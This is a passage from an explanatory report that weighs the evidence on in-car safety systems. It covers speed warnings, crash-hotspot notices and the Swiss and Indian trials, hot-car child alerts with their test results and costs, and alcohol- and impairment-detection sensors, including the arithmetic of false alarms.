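The benefit of a European speed warning depends heavily on how many drivers switch it off, and the published evidence on that is poor. ETSC cites a survey by ACEA, the European carmakers' association, which found that drivers would be 90% likely to turn off a sound warning. The survey predicted behaviour before the rule existed, and carmakers had an interest in the outcome. Al-Ani blames mistaken limits for people turning the system off, and the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026) describes drivers who would rather mute it, but neither gives a measured rate.

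Better data should exist, because the regulation requires carmakers to report the share of driving time or distance with the system on, separately for each of the four responses, and how often drivers override it. National authorities had to pass the totals to the Commission at least every six months for two years from July 2024. Those figures could show whether drivers leave the beep on in everyday use.

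Turning the system back on at each start helps because drivers who want silence must switch it off on every trip. It will not stop drivers who switch it off out of habit.

More accurate warnings would solve only part of the problem, because many drivers do not want even correct ones. In a 2024 survey by the AAA Foundation, half of American drivers admitted going 15 mph over the limit on a freeway in the past month, and 37% admitted going 10 mph over on a residential street. IIHS found that people who speed often are less willing to accept speed assistance of any kind. More drivers accept a warning than a limiter, partly because a warning is easier to ignore. Ghanipoor Machiani, Baradaran and Jahangiri (2025), in *A Holistic Inquiry of Intelligent Speed-Assist Technology*, found the same preference among 286 Californians.

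Drivers' acceptance of speed limiters depends heavily on how far over the limit they act. In the IIHS survey, only a third of drivers supported a limiter that acted at 1 or 2 mph over the limit, and support rose when the margin was 10 mph. Chuck DeWeese, who co-wrote GHSA's guide, tried a limiter in his own pickup and found himself constantly checking the speedometer with a 2 mph margin. He was much happier with 5 mph on local roads and 10 mph on interstates. The European warning starts almost as soon as the car passes the limit, with a tolerance of about 3%, but stops sounding even when the car is well over it. A warning that ignored the first few miles per hour but kept sounding well above them might annoy fewer people and do more good, though nobody seems to have tested that directly against the European design.

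IIHS is moving in roughly that direction. Its draft protocol, published in June 2026, would rate cars sold in the United States on their speed warnings alone, with no credit for limiters. Testers would check that the system comes back on after each restart and that the car reads two signs correctly. They would then drive 5 to 9, 10 to 14, and 15 mph or more over the limit on roads signed at 25 and 45 mph, and record the car's response.

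The draft IIHS test leaves out the difficulties that Thatcham found. It takes place on a straight track in dry daylight, with clean signs of standard size, so a car could do well and still get the speed limit wrong at a slip road. After a first round of testing, IIHS will decide how to turn the results into a rating.

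## Notices about dangerous places

Most speeding drivers can see that they are speeding, but few know when the next junction has had many crashes, so a hazard-area notice can tell even a careful driver something new. We don't know whether these notices prevent crashes. The best field trial found no clear overall difference in hard braking between drivers who got notices and drivers who did not.

### How analysts decide that a place is dangerous

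The simplest method is to count crashes, but that favours busy roads, because more traffic brings more crashes. Dividing the count by the traffic gives a crash rate. Srinivasan, Gross and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability of Safety Management Methods*, a guide for the US Federal Highway Administration, use three invented sites to show how the two measures can disagree:

| Site | Crashes a year | Vehicles a day | Yearly crashes per 1,000 daily vehicles |
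|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2,000 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 5,000 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 11 | 10,000 | 1.1 |

Site 3 has the most crashes and Site 1 the highest rate. But rates make quiet roads look worse than they are, because crashes rise more slowly than traffic. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026), a study of Ohio's roads, found that crashes rise with traffic raised to a power of between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the type of road, so doubling the traffic brings 40% to 62% more crashes. To allow for this, analysts estimate how many crashes a typical road of the same kind and traffic would have, then look for places that have more. In the guide's example, only Site 1 has more crashes than this estimate.

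The best measure of danger depends on the remedy. Repairs should go where a road has more crashes than similar roads, since that suggests a fault engineers can fix. A notice takes a little of each driver's attention, so it should go where the risk per passing vehicle is highest. Site 1 has the highest risk, but even there only about one crash happens per 120,000 passing vehicles, so nearly every driver who got the notice would have been safe without it.

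Luck also moves crash counts a good deal from year to year. An authority that picks the places with the most crashes last year will pick some dangerous places and some unlucky ones, and the unlucky ones will tend to improve whatever anyone does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The standard correction is the empirical Bayes method, which Hauer, Harwood and colleagues, in *Estimating safety by the empirical Bayes method*, explain in a tutorial. It blends the crashes that police recorded at a place with the number predicted from similar roads:

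Expected crashes = w × predicted + (1 − w) × observed, where w = 1 ÷ (1 + predicted ÷ φ)

The number φ comes from data on similar roads. It is higher when those roads are much alike, which gives the prediction more weight. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* works through a one-mile stretch where similar roads have 4 crashes a year, this one had 12, and φ is 5:

- w = 1 ÷ (1 + 4 ÷ 5) = 0.56
- Expected crashes = 0.56 × 4 + 0.44 × 12 = about 7.5 a year

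Suppose an app starts sending notices about this road after its year with 12 crashes. Even if the notices do nothing, crashes will probably fall to about 7.5 a year, and the app's maker could announce a drop of more than a third. Luck affects a longer record less, so if the road had 12 crashes in each of three years, the same formula would give about 9.6 a year.

### Past crashes and live hazards

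Fortune reported in November 2023 that Waze, Google's navigation app, had started to show drivers the words "history of crashes" before they reach a crash-prone stretch of road. Waze says it bases the notices on past crashes, including those its users report, and on features of the route such as its usual traffic, its elevation and whether it is a highway or a local road.

Waze acknowledges on its help page *Get alerts on roads with a history of crashes* that the app can miss unreported crashes and that it treats major and minor crashes alike. The second weakness matters more for saving lives. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a study of freeways in three states in which the share of severe crashes fell as traffic rose. An app that weights all crashes equally could therefore send many notices about crowded junctions where crashes are minor, and few about faster, emptier roads where people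 die.

Crashes on quiet rural roads are also often too scattered to form a cluster. For these roads, the federal guide suggests treating every place with a risky feature, such as a sharp bend, whether or not anyone has crashed there. Notices based on crash history would miss many of these places.

Live notices warn of current hazards. According to DATEX II, a European standard for exchanging traffic data, EU rules from 2013 cover eight kinds: slippery roads; people, animals or debris on the road; unprotected crash sites; short-term roadworks; poor visibility; wrong-way drivers; unmanaged blockages; and exceptional weather. Organisations that hold this information must make it available through a national access point.

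Live notices can come from drivers or from cars. When a driver reports a broken-down car in TomTom's AmiGO app, TomTom adds the report, without personal details, to a feed that other companies can build into their products, according to transportdata.be's *TomTom Safety Related Traffic Information API* (2025). Business Motoring's *Euro NCAP partners with data firm to introduce live hazard warnings* explains that carmakers can share warnings from cars through the cloud service of Data for Road Safety, a partnership of carmakers, service providers and public authorities, or directly from car to car.

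Roadside equipment could also provide warnings. *Evaluation of Infrastructure-based Warning System on Driving Behaviors* (2023) describes an experiment based on a roundabout where 53% of crashes involved a failure to yield. Equipment tracked a driver inside the roundabout and a car about to enter, and warned the driver if the other car was not going to yield. Such a system could warn of a danger that neither driver has noticed, but it would need equipment at each junction and in each car.

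The European system is growing. Euro NCAP (2025) made sharing hazard data a condition of its 2026 speed-assistance rating, and the European Commission is revising the 2013 rules, according to TML's *Safety-related traffic information*. Live notices should be more useful than a crash history because drivers can look for a specific hazard and slow down for it, but they go out of date once the hazard is gone, such as when a broken-down car is towed away. ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership, writes that Data for Road Safety is "already making European roads safer". Proving that would require comparing crashes with and without the notices, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

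### What the trials measured

The main trial of crash-history notices took place in Switzerland. Ryder, Gahr and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing traffic accidents with in-vehicle decision support systems*, searched police records of 266,000 crashes from 2011 to 2015 and found 1,608 spots with at least ten crashes within 15 metres. They had only rough traffic figures and did not adjust for traffic, so many of these hotspots may just have been busy.

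They then followed 57 professional drivers, all men who worked for one company, for four weeks and more than 170,000 km. A phone in the car silently showed 30 of them, picked at random, a warning sign and a few words up to 15 seconds before a hotspot. The other 27 saw no notices, but the researchers also recorded how they drove past hotspots.

The trial measured hard braking, defined as slowing by more than 2 metres per second every second. It was far too small to measure crashes, since at American rates 170,000 km of driving would involve less than one police-reported crash.

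Drivers with notices braked hard on 13.5% of their passes and drivers without them on 14.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ryder and colleagues also found that the more often drivers had seen the notice for a place, the less likely they were to brake hard there. They concluded that drivers learn from repeated notices.

That conclusion looks shaky. The researchers counted repeats only for drivers who got the notices, so their analysis can't show whether those drivers learned from the notices or just got to know the junctions, as the other drivers were also doing. And if repetition had helped a lot, the two groups should have differed more over the full four weeks.

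Hard braking is also an imprecise measure of danger. Drivers braked hard at about one hotspot in seven, so much of it must have been ordinary driving, such as stopping for a light. Ryder's doctoral thesis, *Improving Driver Safety* (2018), gives the measure some support, since places where drivers often braked hard also tended to have more crashes. That does not show that a driver who brakes hard less often at a given place is less likely to crash there. The thesis covers 72 drivers, 18 weeks and 690,000 km, and again reports improvement over time but no immediate effect.

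The improvement in the four-week trial did not appear to extend to drivers who scored low for agreeableness on a short questionnaire. Earlier research links low agreeableness to reckless and angry driving. The sample is small, but the result fits the pattern with speed warnings, which the drivers who need them most are the least willing to accept.

Ryder and colleagues contrast their results with more promising ones from simulators and controlled tests. In one of those studies, near an arch-shaped bridge that blocked drivers' view of a junction, telling drivers what had caused earlier crashes worked better than describing the road layout. Notices may help most where the danger is hard to see, but half the hotspot passes in the Swiss trial were at places with notices about right of way, crossroads or rear-end collisions.

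India's iRASTE project measured crashes, but any effect on them is evidence for collision and lane warnings, not for notices about dangerous places. Its buses carry a camera pointed at the road, and Deccan Chronicle's *AI-based iRASTE helps reduce road accidents* lists four alerts: for a likely collision ahead, following too closely, a pedestrian or rider in front, and drifting out of lane.

In Nagpur, 150 city buses with the system had 41% fewer accidents per bus from January to August 2023 than 250 buses without it, according to INAI, an AI research centre in Hyderabad that helped run the project. *Re-imagine Road Safety with the predictive power of AI* (Konala, 2024) gives 2.3 accidents per 50 equipped buses and 4.0 per 50 others, or about 7 accidents against 20. These numbers are so small that, if the system made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable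 about one time in seven.

A follow-up that ended in July 2024, on three highways in the state of Telangana, had a better comparison. From April 2023 to March 2024, equipped buses had 40% fewer accidents than other buses from the same depots on the same routes. The developers report the percentage without the number of accidents, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

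Nagpur's drivers also triggered fewer alerts per kilometre as the project went on, and their average risk score, which is based on those alerts, fell by 30%. But *Building AI and Human Capital for Road Safety* (2023) reports that the project ranked drivers by the alerts they triggered and gave small gifts to those who moved up or stayed near the top, so some of the fall may come from the ranking rather than the alerts. Early on, only about 48% of drivers had reduced their alerts, Telangana Today reported, and results varied from month to month.

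Instead of sending drivers a notice, some truck fleets automatically slow the vehicle in areas they have marked on a map. Western Express, a carrier with 3,600 trucks, had 22% fewer weather-related incidents in the first quarter of 2026 than the average of earlier years, its safety director said in *Fleets cite safety, financial gains with intelligent speed assist*. This is the company's own figure, and a milder winter could have produced the same drop. The figure is also for a limiter, which drivers can't ignore as they could a message on a phone. Another fleet used the same kind of map to keep trucks away from low bridges and recorded nearly 90% fewer bridge strikes.

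### How many notices, and for whom

The Swiss drivers each saw about 460 notices in four weeks, or about 22 per working day. They were driving for an employer as part of a study, and private motorists might well have turned the app off. Crash-history notices almost never require action, and drivers tend to stop reacting to warnings of that kind.

Waze limits the number of alerts it shows about crash-prone roads. If a route has several of these roads, the app shows alerts only for the most critical, and it may show none on roads that the user drives often. The company says this is to minimise distraction.

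This design seems to conflict with the Swiss finding. If notices work only through repetition, Waze withholds them from the people most likely to benefit. But if the Swiss drivers were just getting to know the junctions, Waze is right, because strangers need the notices more than regular users, who already know the road. Waze has enough users to test this by switching the notices off at random for some of them and comparing hard braking, or even crashes, between the two groups.

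### Repairing the place instead

A repaired junction protects everyone who uses it, including pedestrians, drivers without the app and drivers too drunk to read a message. Ryder and colleagues argue that notices are cheap, easy to spread and a useful complement to rebuilding roads, but nobody seems to have compared how many lives the two approaches save per dollar.

The best argument for notices is that repairs are often slow. In Nagpur, the iRASTE team examined 117 reported danger spots and classed 38 as black spots, the usual Indian term for places with many crashes. It gave the roads' owners a design for each in September 2022, and by April 2024 repairs were complete at four. *Road Safety System in Rajasthan* (2026), by India's national auditor, the CAG, found that a significant share of that state's black spots also remained unrepaired. India has 180,000 road deaths a year, and in November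 2026 its roads minister, Nitin Gadkari, was still urging engineers to eliminate black spots, according to Hindustan Times' *Nitin Gadkari urges engineers to ensure zero black spots on roads* (2026).

The Nagpur designs include shorter pedestrian crossings, raised slip lanes and better lighting. Konala estimates that the full set of repairs would cut crashes by 66% and deaths by 40%, but this is a forecast based on four locations. After the team added night reflectors and other measures at one black spot, measured speeds there fell by 20% to 40%, much more than any notice has achieved. If average speed there fell by 20%, deaths would fall by roughly half or more under the power model.

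The project's collision alerts can also be used to find dangerous places, whether or not drivers respond to them. In a thesis on the Nagpur data, Mishra mapped where alerts from 200 buses clustered, so that the city could find these places before people crashed there. The team listed 20 such places in Nagpur from the first half of 2023, and reported another 60 on the Telangana highways to the road authorities. Alert counts, like crash counts, need to be corrected for traffic, since there will be more alerts wherever many buses run. The method also covers only roads with equipped buses, so it could miss the rural roads where scattered crashes are hardest to find in police records.

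## Alerts for a child left in the car

A parent who has forgotten a baby is able and willing to act on a reminder, unlike many drivers who get a speed or lane warning. But the most common hot-car alert only reminds the driver to check the back seat, so it can do little to prevent the nearly half of hot-car deaths in which a child climbs into a parked car or a caregiver leaves the child there on purpose.

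### How the deaths happen

Annual counts of US children who die of heatstroke in vehicles differ slightly by source. For 2025, the running tally *Heatstroke Deaths of Children in Vehicles* lists 35 deaths, and NHTSA's *Parked Cars Get Hot Fast* (2026) lists 31. Kids and Car Safety's *Child Hot Car Deaths Data Analysis* lists 54 deaths for 2018 and 27 for 2020, compared with 53 and 25 in the tally. The charity's overall total is 1,199, compared with the tally's 1,071, mainly because the charity's count starts in 1990.

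Part of the reason is that the tally relies on media reports, so its compiler can miss a death or add one late. Its figure for 2019 was 52 in September 2020 and later rose to 53. Compilers also have to decide whether to count borderline cases. Wiacek, Firey and Herrera (2022), in *NHTSA Special Crash Investigations*, investigated all 52 deaths then listed for 2019. One was a three-year-old whose official cause of death was an infection of the heart muscle, and another was a two-year-old whose mother had left her in a car with the heater running on a mild night.

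The circumstances matter more than the exact total, because they determine which deaths an alert could prevent. The counts below are the tally's.

| How the child came to be in the car | Deaths, 1998–2025 | Average per year | Rear-seat reminder | Occupant detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver forgot the child | 551 | 20 | Could help | Could help |
| Child got in alone | 248 | 9 | No help | Could help if it works in a parked car |
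| Caregiver knowingly left the child | 228 | 8 | Little help | Could help if the alarm reaches someone else or the car cools itself |
| Unknown | 14 | Less than 1 | | |

In the 2019 investigations, about three-quarters of the forgotten children were under two. In 16 of the 28 incidents, the child was supposed to be going to daycare. In 12, the day was unusual in some way, or the parent who normally did the daycare run was not doing it. One father, for example, dropped his wife at work first and then drove home with his daughter still in the back. In three incidents, two adults each thought the other had taken the child inside.

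Across all 50 incidents in 2019, the child was in the car for about six hours on average, and the shortest time was about 45 minutes. NHTSA says a car can heat up by 20 degrees Fahrenheit in ten minutes, so an alert has to come quickly. In most of these cases, though, an alert ten minutes late would still have left time for a rescue.

### Rear-seat reminders

A rear-seat reminder relies on the switches in the rear doors. Prasad and Snyder (2024), in *Testing Rear-Door-Logic Based Unattended Child Reminder Systems*, tested 12 cars for NHTSA. In most of them, the system arms when someone opens and closes a rear door while the car is on or up to ten minutes before it is switched on. When the driver switches the car off, a message such as "Check rear seats" appears with a sound. Most systems then stay off until someone opens a rear door again.

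Prasad and Snyder put a dummy in each car, drove the car on several kinds of trip and recorded whether the alert came at the end. They tested one car in two modes, so there are 13 results for each kind of trip.

| What happened on the trip | No alert at the end |
|---|---|
| Child in the back from the start, no stops | 0 of 13 |
| Child got in partway, with the engine running | 0 of 13 |
| Two children at the start, one got out partway | 2 of 13 |
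| Driver switched off for a short stop, such as for fuel | 9 of 13 |
| Child got into a parked car | 13 of 13 |

The most worrying failure happens when a parent stops for fuel, because fuel stops are so ordinary. The reminder comes at the pump, when the parent may still remember the child, and does not come again at work.

The way the systems arm probably also causes many useless reminders. A parent who opens the rear door at daycare to take the child out and drives on within ten minutes arms the system again, so the message appears at work even though the back seat is empty. If the parent forgets to stop at daycare one day, the same message appears at work, and by then the parent may have dismissed it a hundred times. Consumer Reports (2023), which wants NHTSA to require occupant detection, raised this concern about alert fatigue.

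A better design could remove some useless reminders. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (2021) recommends that the system arm only if the door stays open long enough for someone to help a passenger in. The Toyota Camry's manual already says the system may ignore a door that closes within two seconds. Such a rule would prevent reminders for drivers who toss a bag onto the seat, but not for those who have just unbuckled a child.

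The messages are also easy to miss. Nine of the cars used the same chime for this alert as for another, such as the one for an unfastened seat belt or for shifting into Park. The Camry's message lasts about six seconds. Prasad and Snyder note that "check rear seats" could be mistaken for a warning about a fault with the seats. Drivers can switch the system off permanently, and only the Ford Maverick prompts them every six months to turn it back on.

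### Deaths in cars that had a reminder

Nobody seems to have measured whether reminders save lives. Prasad and Snyder say they designed their tests to compare systems, not to judge whether the systems prevent deaths. A June 2026 letter in the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *After Years of Delay, Blumenthal Demands U.S. DOT Finalize Rule* (2026) presses NHTSA for an overdue rule on these alerts and claims the agency found reminders "inadequate in saving lives", which goes further than the 2024 tests do.

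The letter also cites a count by Kids and Car Safety of at least 14 children who died in cars with end-of-trip reminders. Without a comparison, this number cannot show that reminders fail. At the average rate, about 185 children die in five years. Suppose that the 14 deaths happened over five years, and that reminders do nothing:

- If 20% of the cars that carry small children had reminders, about 37 of the 185 deaths would be in those cars. A count of 14 would then suggest that reminders work well.
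- If only 5% had them, about 9 of the deaths would be in those cars, and 14 would suggest that they don't work at all.

The true share is unknown. The count is a minimum because investigators and reporters may not record how a car was equipped. It may also include children who climbed in by themselves, whom no reminder could have helped.

Individual cases are more informative about how reminders fail. CBS News' *Dozens of kids die in hot cars each year* describes the case of Tyler Cestia, whose two-year-old son died in his truck while he was at work. Cestia was not supposed to do the drop-off that day, and the boy was sitting out of sight behind him. The truck had a reminder, which he compared to the seat-belt beep. He and his wife had assumed that it sensed a child's weight, and she said it gave them "a false sense of security". A reminder could therefore do some harm if parents drop their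 own precautions because they think the car is checking for a child. It is not known how often this happens.

### Detecting the child

Transport Canada, the Canadian transport department, lists several kinds of sensor for occupant detection, each with its own weaknesses:

- Radar sends radio waves into the cabin and measures the reflections. When a sleeping baby's chest rises by a millimetre, the round trip gets about two millimetres shorter, and the change repeats with each breath.
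- Pressure sensors register weight on a seat. A heavy bag could set one off, and a child on the floor would not.
- Carbon dioxide sensors measure the gas that a person breathes out. It takes time to build up, and an open window would slow it further.
- Cameras rely on software to find a person in the picture, so a blanket or the back of a child seat could hide a baby.

Euro NCAP defines direct sensing as detecting a heartbeat, breathing, movement or another sign of life, which a pressure sensor alone does not do.

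The child's position matters too. In 2019, 36 of the 52 children were strapped into child seats, but four were on the floor behind the front seats. *Analysis of Sensor Technologies for Pediatric Vehicular Heatstroke Prevention*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reviewed 353 deaths and found that some of the children were in the trunk. It recommends that the car also alert a second person, in case the caregiver does not have a phone at hand. Alerting a second person might also save some of the children whom caregivers leave knowingly, since those caregivers already know the child is in the car.

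Most systems start with a reminder and escalate to stronger alerts. According to its manual, the Hyundai Tucson shows a message when the driver gets out and turns on a motion sensor once the driver has locked the car. If the sensor detects movement, the horn sounds for about 25 seconds, up to eight times. The sensor keeps working for up to eight hours. Some of Hyundai's Genesis models also send an alert to the owner's phone. Other systems can turn on the air conditioning, which helps even if nobody responds.

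According to the manual, the Tucson's second-stage motion sensor starts only after the first-stage, door-based message has appeared. In Prasad and Snyder's tests, that message did not appear at the end of the trip with a fuel stop, or when a child got into the parked car. The motion sensor, which they did not test, would presumably have stayed off too. The driver can also cancel the sensor with one press of a button. In Virginia Tech's *How technology and smarter habits can protect your child* (2026), the researcher Laurel Glenn warns that systems with several steps can fail in this way, and advises parents to test theirs.

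### How well the sensors work

In 2012, NHTSA said in *New Research Says Current Warning Systems Designed to Detect Children* that it could not recommend that parents rely on devices meant to detect a child left in a car. In *Testing of Unattended Child Reminder Systems*, Prasad and Wetli (2022) found that all nine systems they tried worked as designed, though the systems differed in how they handled real-life situations.

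Radar looks like the best current option, but it is not yet dependable. Transport Canada and the National Research Council of Canada found that radar was the most effective technology, though none was perfect. NHTSA tested radar in the Genesis GV70, the Toyota Sienna and other vehicles, using dummies that simulate newborns. Detection rates varied between vehicles and between seats in the same vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of NHTSA's Research on Unattended Child Reminder Systems (UCRS)* (2026), and parents have no easy way to know which seats have lower rates.

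Since 2025, Euro NCAP has given points only for direct-sensing systems, which it assesses using the carmaker's information and laboratory checks. Its scenarios include a child left behind and a child who gets into the car alone. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *CPD Systems in Euro NCAP Vehicles*, the share of rated cars with direct sensing rose from 12% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, while the share with indirect systems fell from 46% to 27%. All the cars with direct sensing had a battery for propulsion, perhaps because running a sensor or air conditioner in a parked car takes a lot of power.

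Smart Eye, a company that sells in-car sensing, says that for 2026 the systems must cover every seat and footwell and detect children up to age six. All 26 children on the 2026 US list were six or younger. The requirement excludes the luggage area, so a child who climbs into the trunk could still go undetected.

None of these organisations seems to have published a rate of false alarms. GlobalAutoRegs' *Pediatric Vehicular Heatstroke* (2026) says NHTSA found that pressure sensors and capacitive sensors, which respond to a nearby body, are at risk of false alarms. The rate matters because cars park so often. If each of 243 million US vehicles parks 1,000 times a year, a system that is wrong once in 1,000 times would sound every car's horn for no reason about once a year. If it were wrong once in a million times, there would still be 243,000 false alarms a year, compared with 37 deaths.

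That comparison is too harsh, because many children survive being left in cars. Glenn cites Australian data showing that people rescue over 5,000 children left in cars each year. At the same rate per person, the United States would have about 60,000 rescues a year, and an alarm could speed up many of them. A system that was wrong once in a million times would then give about four false alarms for every real one, which most people would probably tolerate.

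### Italy's compulsory alarms

A 2018 Italian law requires anyone who drives a child under four to use an alarm, even in an older car. The alarm can be part of the child seat, part of the car or a separate device, according to Polizia di Stato's *Da oggi in vigore i sistemi antiabbandono*. Blitz Quotidiano reported that fines of €83 to €333 began on 6 March 2020.

Italy's law ought to be the best test of such alarms anywhere, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of deaths before and after it. *Dispositivi per prevenire l'abbandono di bambini nei veicoli chiusi*, an article about the law, reports that Italy had no database that recorded these deaths separately, which the national statistics office confirmed. The nearest thing to a baseline is *Children left unattended in parked vehicles*, which searched news reports and found 16 cases, including children who survived, in the 16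 months to August 2012.

Even good records might not show whether the alarms prevent deaths. A country that averaged one such death a year would, by chance, have none in about one in seven two-year periods. Italy's alarms depend on parents fitting and maintaining them. NHTSA found that devices connected by Bluetooth gave alerts at varying distances, depending on signal strength. An alarm in a child seat also does not protect a child who climbs into a parked car.

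### Cost

Rear-seat reminders should cost very little because they use door switches that cars already have. At that price, they would be worth having even if they saved only one or two children a year. Carmakers agreed in 2019 to make them standard by the 2025 model year.

Radar costs more. CBS News reports, from government documents, that it would add "as little as $20" to the price of a car. That is a minimum, not an average. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so the cost would be at least $320 million a year. Once every vehicle had radar, the cost per death prevented would depend on how well it worked:

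- All 37 deaths prevented: $320 million ÷ 37 = about $9 million each
- Half prevented: $320 million ÷ 18.5 = about $17 million each

The US Department of Transportation has recently valued a prevented death at a little over $13 million. Counting only deaths, radar at $20 would have to prevent nearly two-thirds of them to be worth its cost, and at $50 it would not be worth its cost even if it prevented every death. Including injuries would strengthen the case for radar. Kids and Car Safety knows of at least 7,500 children who have survived with injuries since 1990, or about 200 a year.

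Hilary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, told CBS News that many buyers have no children and may not want to pay for such systems. Her point about price is fair, but children also get into other people's cars. In one of the 2019 cases, a two-year-old went missing from his family's apartment, and 250 to 300 people searched for him. The next morning, the son of another car's owner found him inside it.

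## Detecting drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers

Impairment is a matter of degree. A tired driver, a driver reading a text and a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.10 can all drift across a lane in the same way. The legal limit for alcohol gives engineers a number to measure against, but drowsiness and distraction have no similar limit.

### Measuring alcohol in breath and skin

The 2021 law on drunk-driving technology calls for passive equipment, which works without any action by the people in the car. The longest-running attempt to build it is the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS), which NHTSA started in 2008 with the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, a non-profit that carmakers fund. NHTSA's *In-Vehicle Alcohol Detection Research* (2024) describes DADSS as a study of feasibility, benefits and policy problems. According to MADD, government and industry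 have spent over $100 million on DADSS.

DADSS's main product is a breath sensor on the steering column or instrument panel. By the time a driver's breath gets there, cabin air has diluted it by an unknown amount. *Development of the DADSS Breath Alcohol Sensor System for Automobiles* (2026) explains that the sensor corrects for this by measuring carbon dioxide in the same sample with infrared light. Exhaled breath is about 5% carbon dioxide and ordinary air only about 0.04%. If the sensor finds roughly 0.5%, cabin air has diluted the breath about tenfold, so the software multiplies the alcohol reading by ten.

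Researchers at McLean Hospital, a Harvard-affiliated psychiatric hospital, tested the sensors on 70 volunteers between 2015 and 2023. The volunteers drank measured doses of alcohol, then breathed towards the sensors while the researchers drew blood every two or five minutes. Across some 9,000 pairs of readings, the correlation between breath and blood alcohol readings was 0.89, so the breath reading accounted for about 79% of the variation in blood alcohol.

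*Development of the DADSS Breath Alcohol Sensor System for Automobiles* calls this "exceptionally accurate", which seems too generous for a device that might stop a car from starting. The raw readings ran high. On the study's fitted line, a reading of 0.08, the legal limit, corresponded to a true blood alcohol level of about 0.074. Software can correct a steady bias like that but not the scatter around the line, and the study does not report how often the sensor would have wrongly shown a driver to be over or under the limit.

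The volunteers sat in a recliner with the sensors on microphone stands in front of their faces, so the results don't cover conditions in a car, such as an open window or a sober driver with drunk passengers. The researchers tested the third-generation sensor, which needs a breath aimed at it. Only the fourth generation is meant to work passively. Alcohol also lingers in the mouth for 15 to 20 minutes after a drink, so a driver who has just finished a small glass of wine could get a reading well above their blood alcohol level.

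DADSS is behind schedule. In December 2024, NHTSA reported that a sensor able to measure an alcohol concentration of 0.08 should be ready to license by the end of 2025, and that building it into cars would take another 18 to 24 months. DADSS now expects to finish the passive sensor by the end of 2026 and start licensing it in early 2027. If carmakers still need 18 to 24 months after that, the first cars with the sensor would arrive between late 2028 and early 2029.

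The programme says that commercial licences for its current breath-based design are not yet available and that qualified companies can get only prototypes for internal testing. This conflicts with MADD's statement that carmakers received the design package in 2025, though MADD may have meant an earlier design. MADD's estimate that the breath system would cost $150 to $200 per car at first is therefore a forecast for a product that no carmaker has yet built into a car for sale.

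The second DADSS sensor works by touch. The driver puts a finger on a surface such as the start button, and a laser shines light into the skin. Alcohol absorbs some wavelengths more than others, so the light that comes back indicates how much is in the tissue. A passenger's breath could not affect the reading, and drivers have to touch the controls anyway. The sensor has worked in the laboratory but still needs to be smaller, cheaper and more durable. DADSS suspended work on it in April 2025 because funding came late and the breath sensor took priority.

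### Inferring impairment from eyes and steering

A camera records how far the driver's eyes are open, how large the pupils are and where the driver is looking. Software infers the driver's state from these measurements, but the camera cannot measure alcohol. The method requires no action from the driver, and it is cheap because many new cars already have the camera.

*Is in-vehicle technology better than humans at identifying alcohol impairment* (Eichelberger, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is a study for IIHS in which 36 adults drove a simulator sober and at four breath-alcohol levels from 0.055 to 0.10 while a camera tracked their eyes. Police officers watched videos of the same people and rated them for signs of impairment.

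The researchers scored each method by the chance that it would rate a drive at or above the alcohol threshold as more likely to be over than a drive below it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. At a threshold of 0.05, the camera and the officers both scored 0.75. At 0.08, the camera scored 0.63 and the officers 0.64, not far above guessing. The camera was better at predicting how much the drivers weaved in their lane, explaining 36% of the variation against 22% for the officers. So it may be more useful for spotting bad driving than for estimating blood alcohol levels.

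Software can also monitor steering, speed and lane position. NHTSA says nobody yet knows how well such data identify alcohol impairment. It says hybrid systems, which combine several measures, are promising, but it knows of only two prototypes.

Inference has one advantage over the DADSS sensors, which detect only alcohol, in that it can also pick up impairment from other causes. A breath sensor would not have stopped the driver in the North Las Vegas crash, who had taken cocaine and PCP. But telling the causes of impairment apart is difficult. NHTSA listed this among the unsolved problems in a 2024 notice, and the companies that say they have solved it are selling products that do it. *CorrActions taps AI for software-based driver impairment detection system* (Menzies, 2025) reports one firm's claim that its software can distinguish drugs from other causes.

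The first camera systems for detecting drunk drivers are nearing the market. According to MADD, the supplier Seeing Machines announced in September 2025 that its system could detect alcohol impairment, and Smart Eye announced in January 2026 that two Japanese car models would have its version in 2028. MADD reports that Euro NCAP planned to start awarding points for impairment detection in mid-2026. Given the simulator results, these systems probably cannot reliably distinguish a driver at 0.07 from one at 0.09. They may do much better with very drunk drivers, who cause most drunk-driving deaths.

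### The false-alarm arithmetic

In a February 2026 report, NHTSA told Congress that no in-vehicle technology in production can passively measure a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or higher. An earlier assessment of 331 technologies found no product on sale that could identify alcohol impairment while someone was driving. The agency also called the error rate around the legal limit "unacceptably high".

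Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, estimates that 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving took place in 2020, or about one trip in 1,800. Suppose that every car has a detector that is right 99.9% of the time, for sober and drunk drivers alike:

- Sober drivers wrongly flagged: 226.9 billion × 0.1% = 227 million
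- Drunk drivers correctly flagged: 127 million × 99.9% = 126.9 million
- Drunk drivers missed: 127 million × 0.1% = 127,000
- Share of flagged drivers who are drunk: 126.9 ÷ (126.9 + 226.9) = 36%

Nearly two-thirds of the drivers the system flagged would be sober, because sober trips are so much more common that even a tiny error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct detections. The CDC's figure is based on self-reports and may be too low, but even if the true number were twice as high, only 53% of flagged drivers would be drunk.

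NHTSA itself writes that 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, not 227 million. It does not show its working, but any of these assumptions could explain the gap:

- Only new cars have the system. New vehicles are about 16 million of the 243 million on the road, so the first year would bring about 15 million errors. The total would then grow every year towards 227 million.
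- Only people who have been drinking can trigger a false alarm. If they made between 1% and 10% of trips, there would be 2 to 23 million errors. This is reasonable for a breath sensor, which should read zero for someone who has had nothing, but not for a camera that mistakes tiredness for drink.
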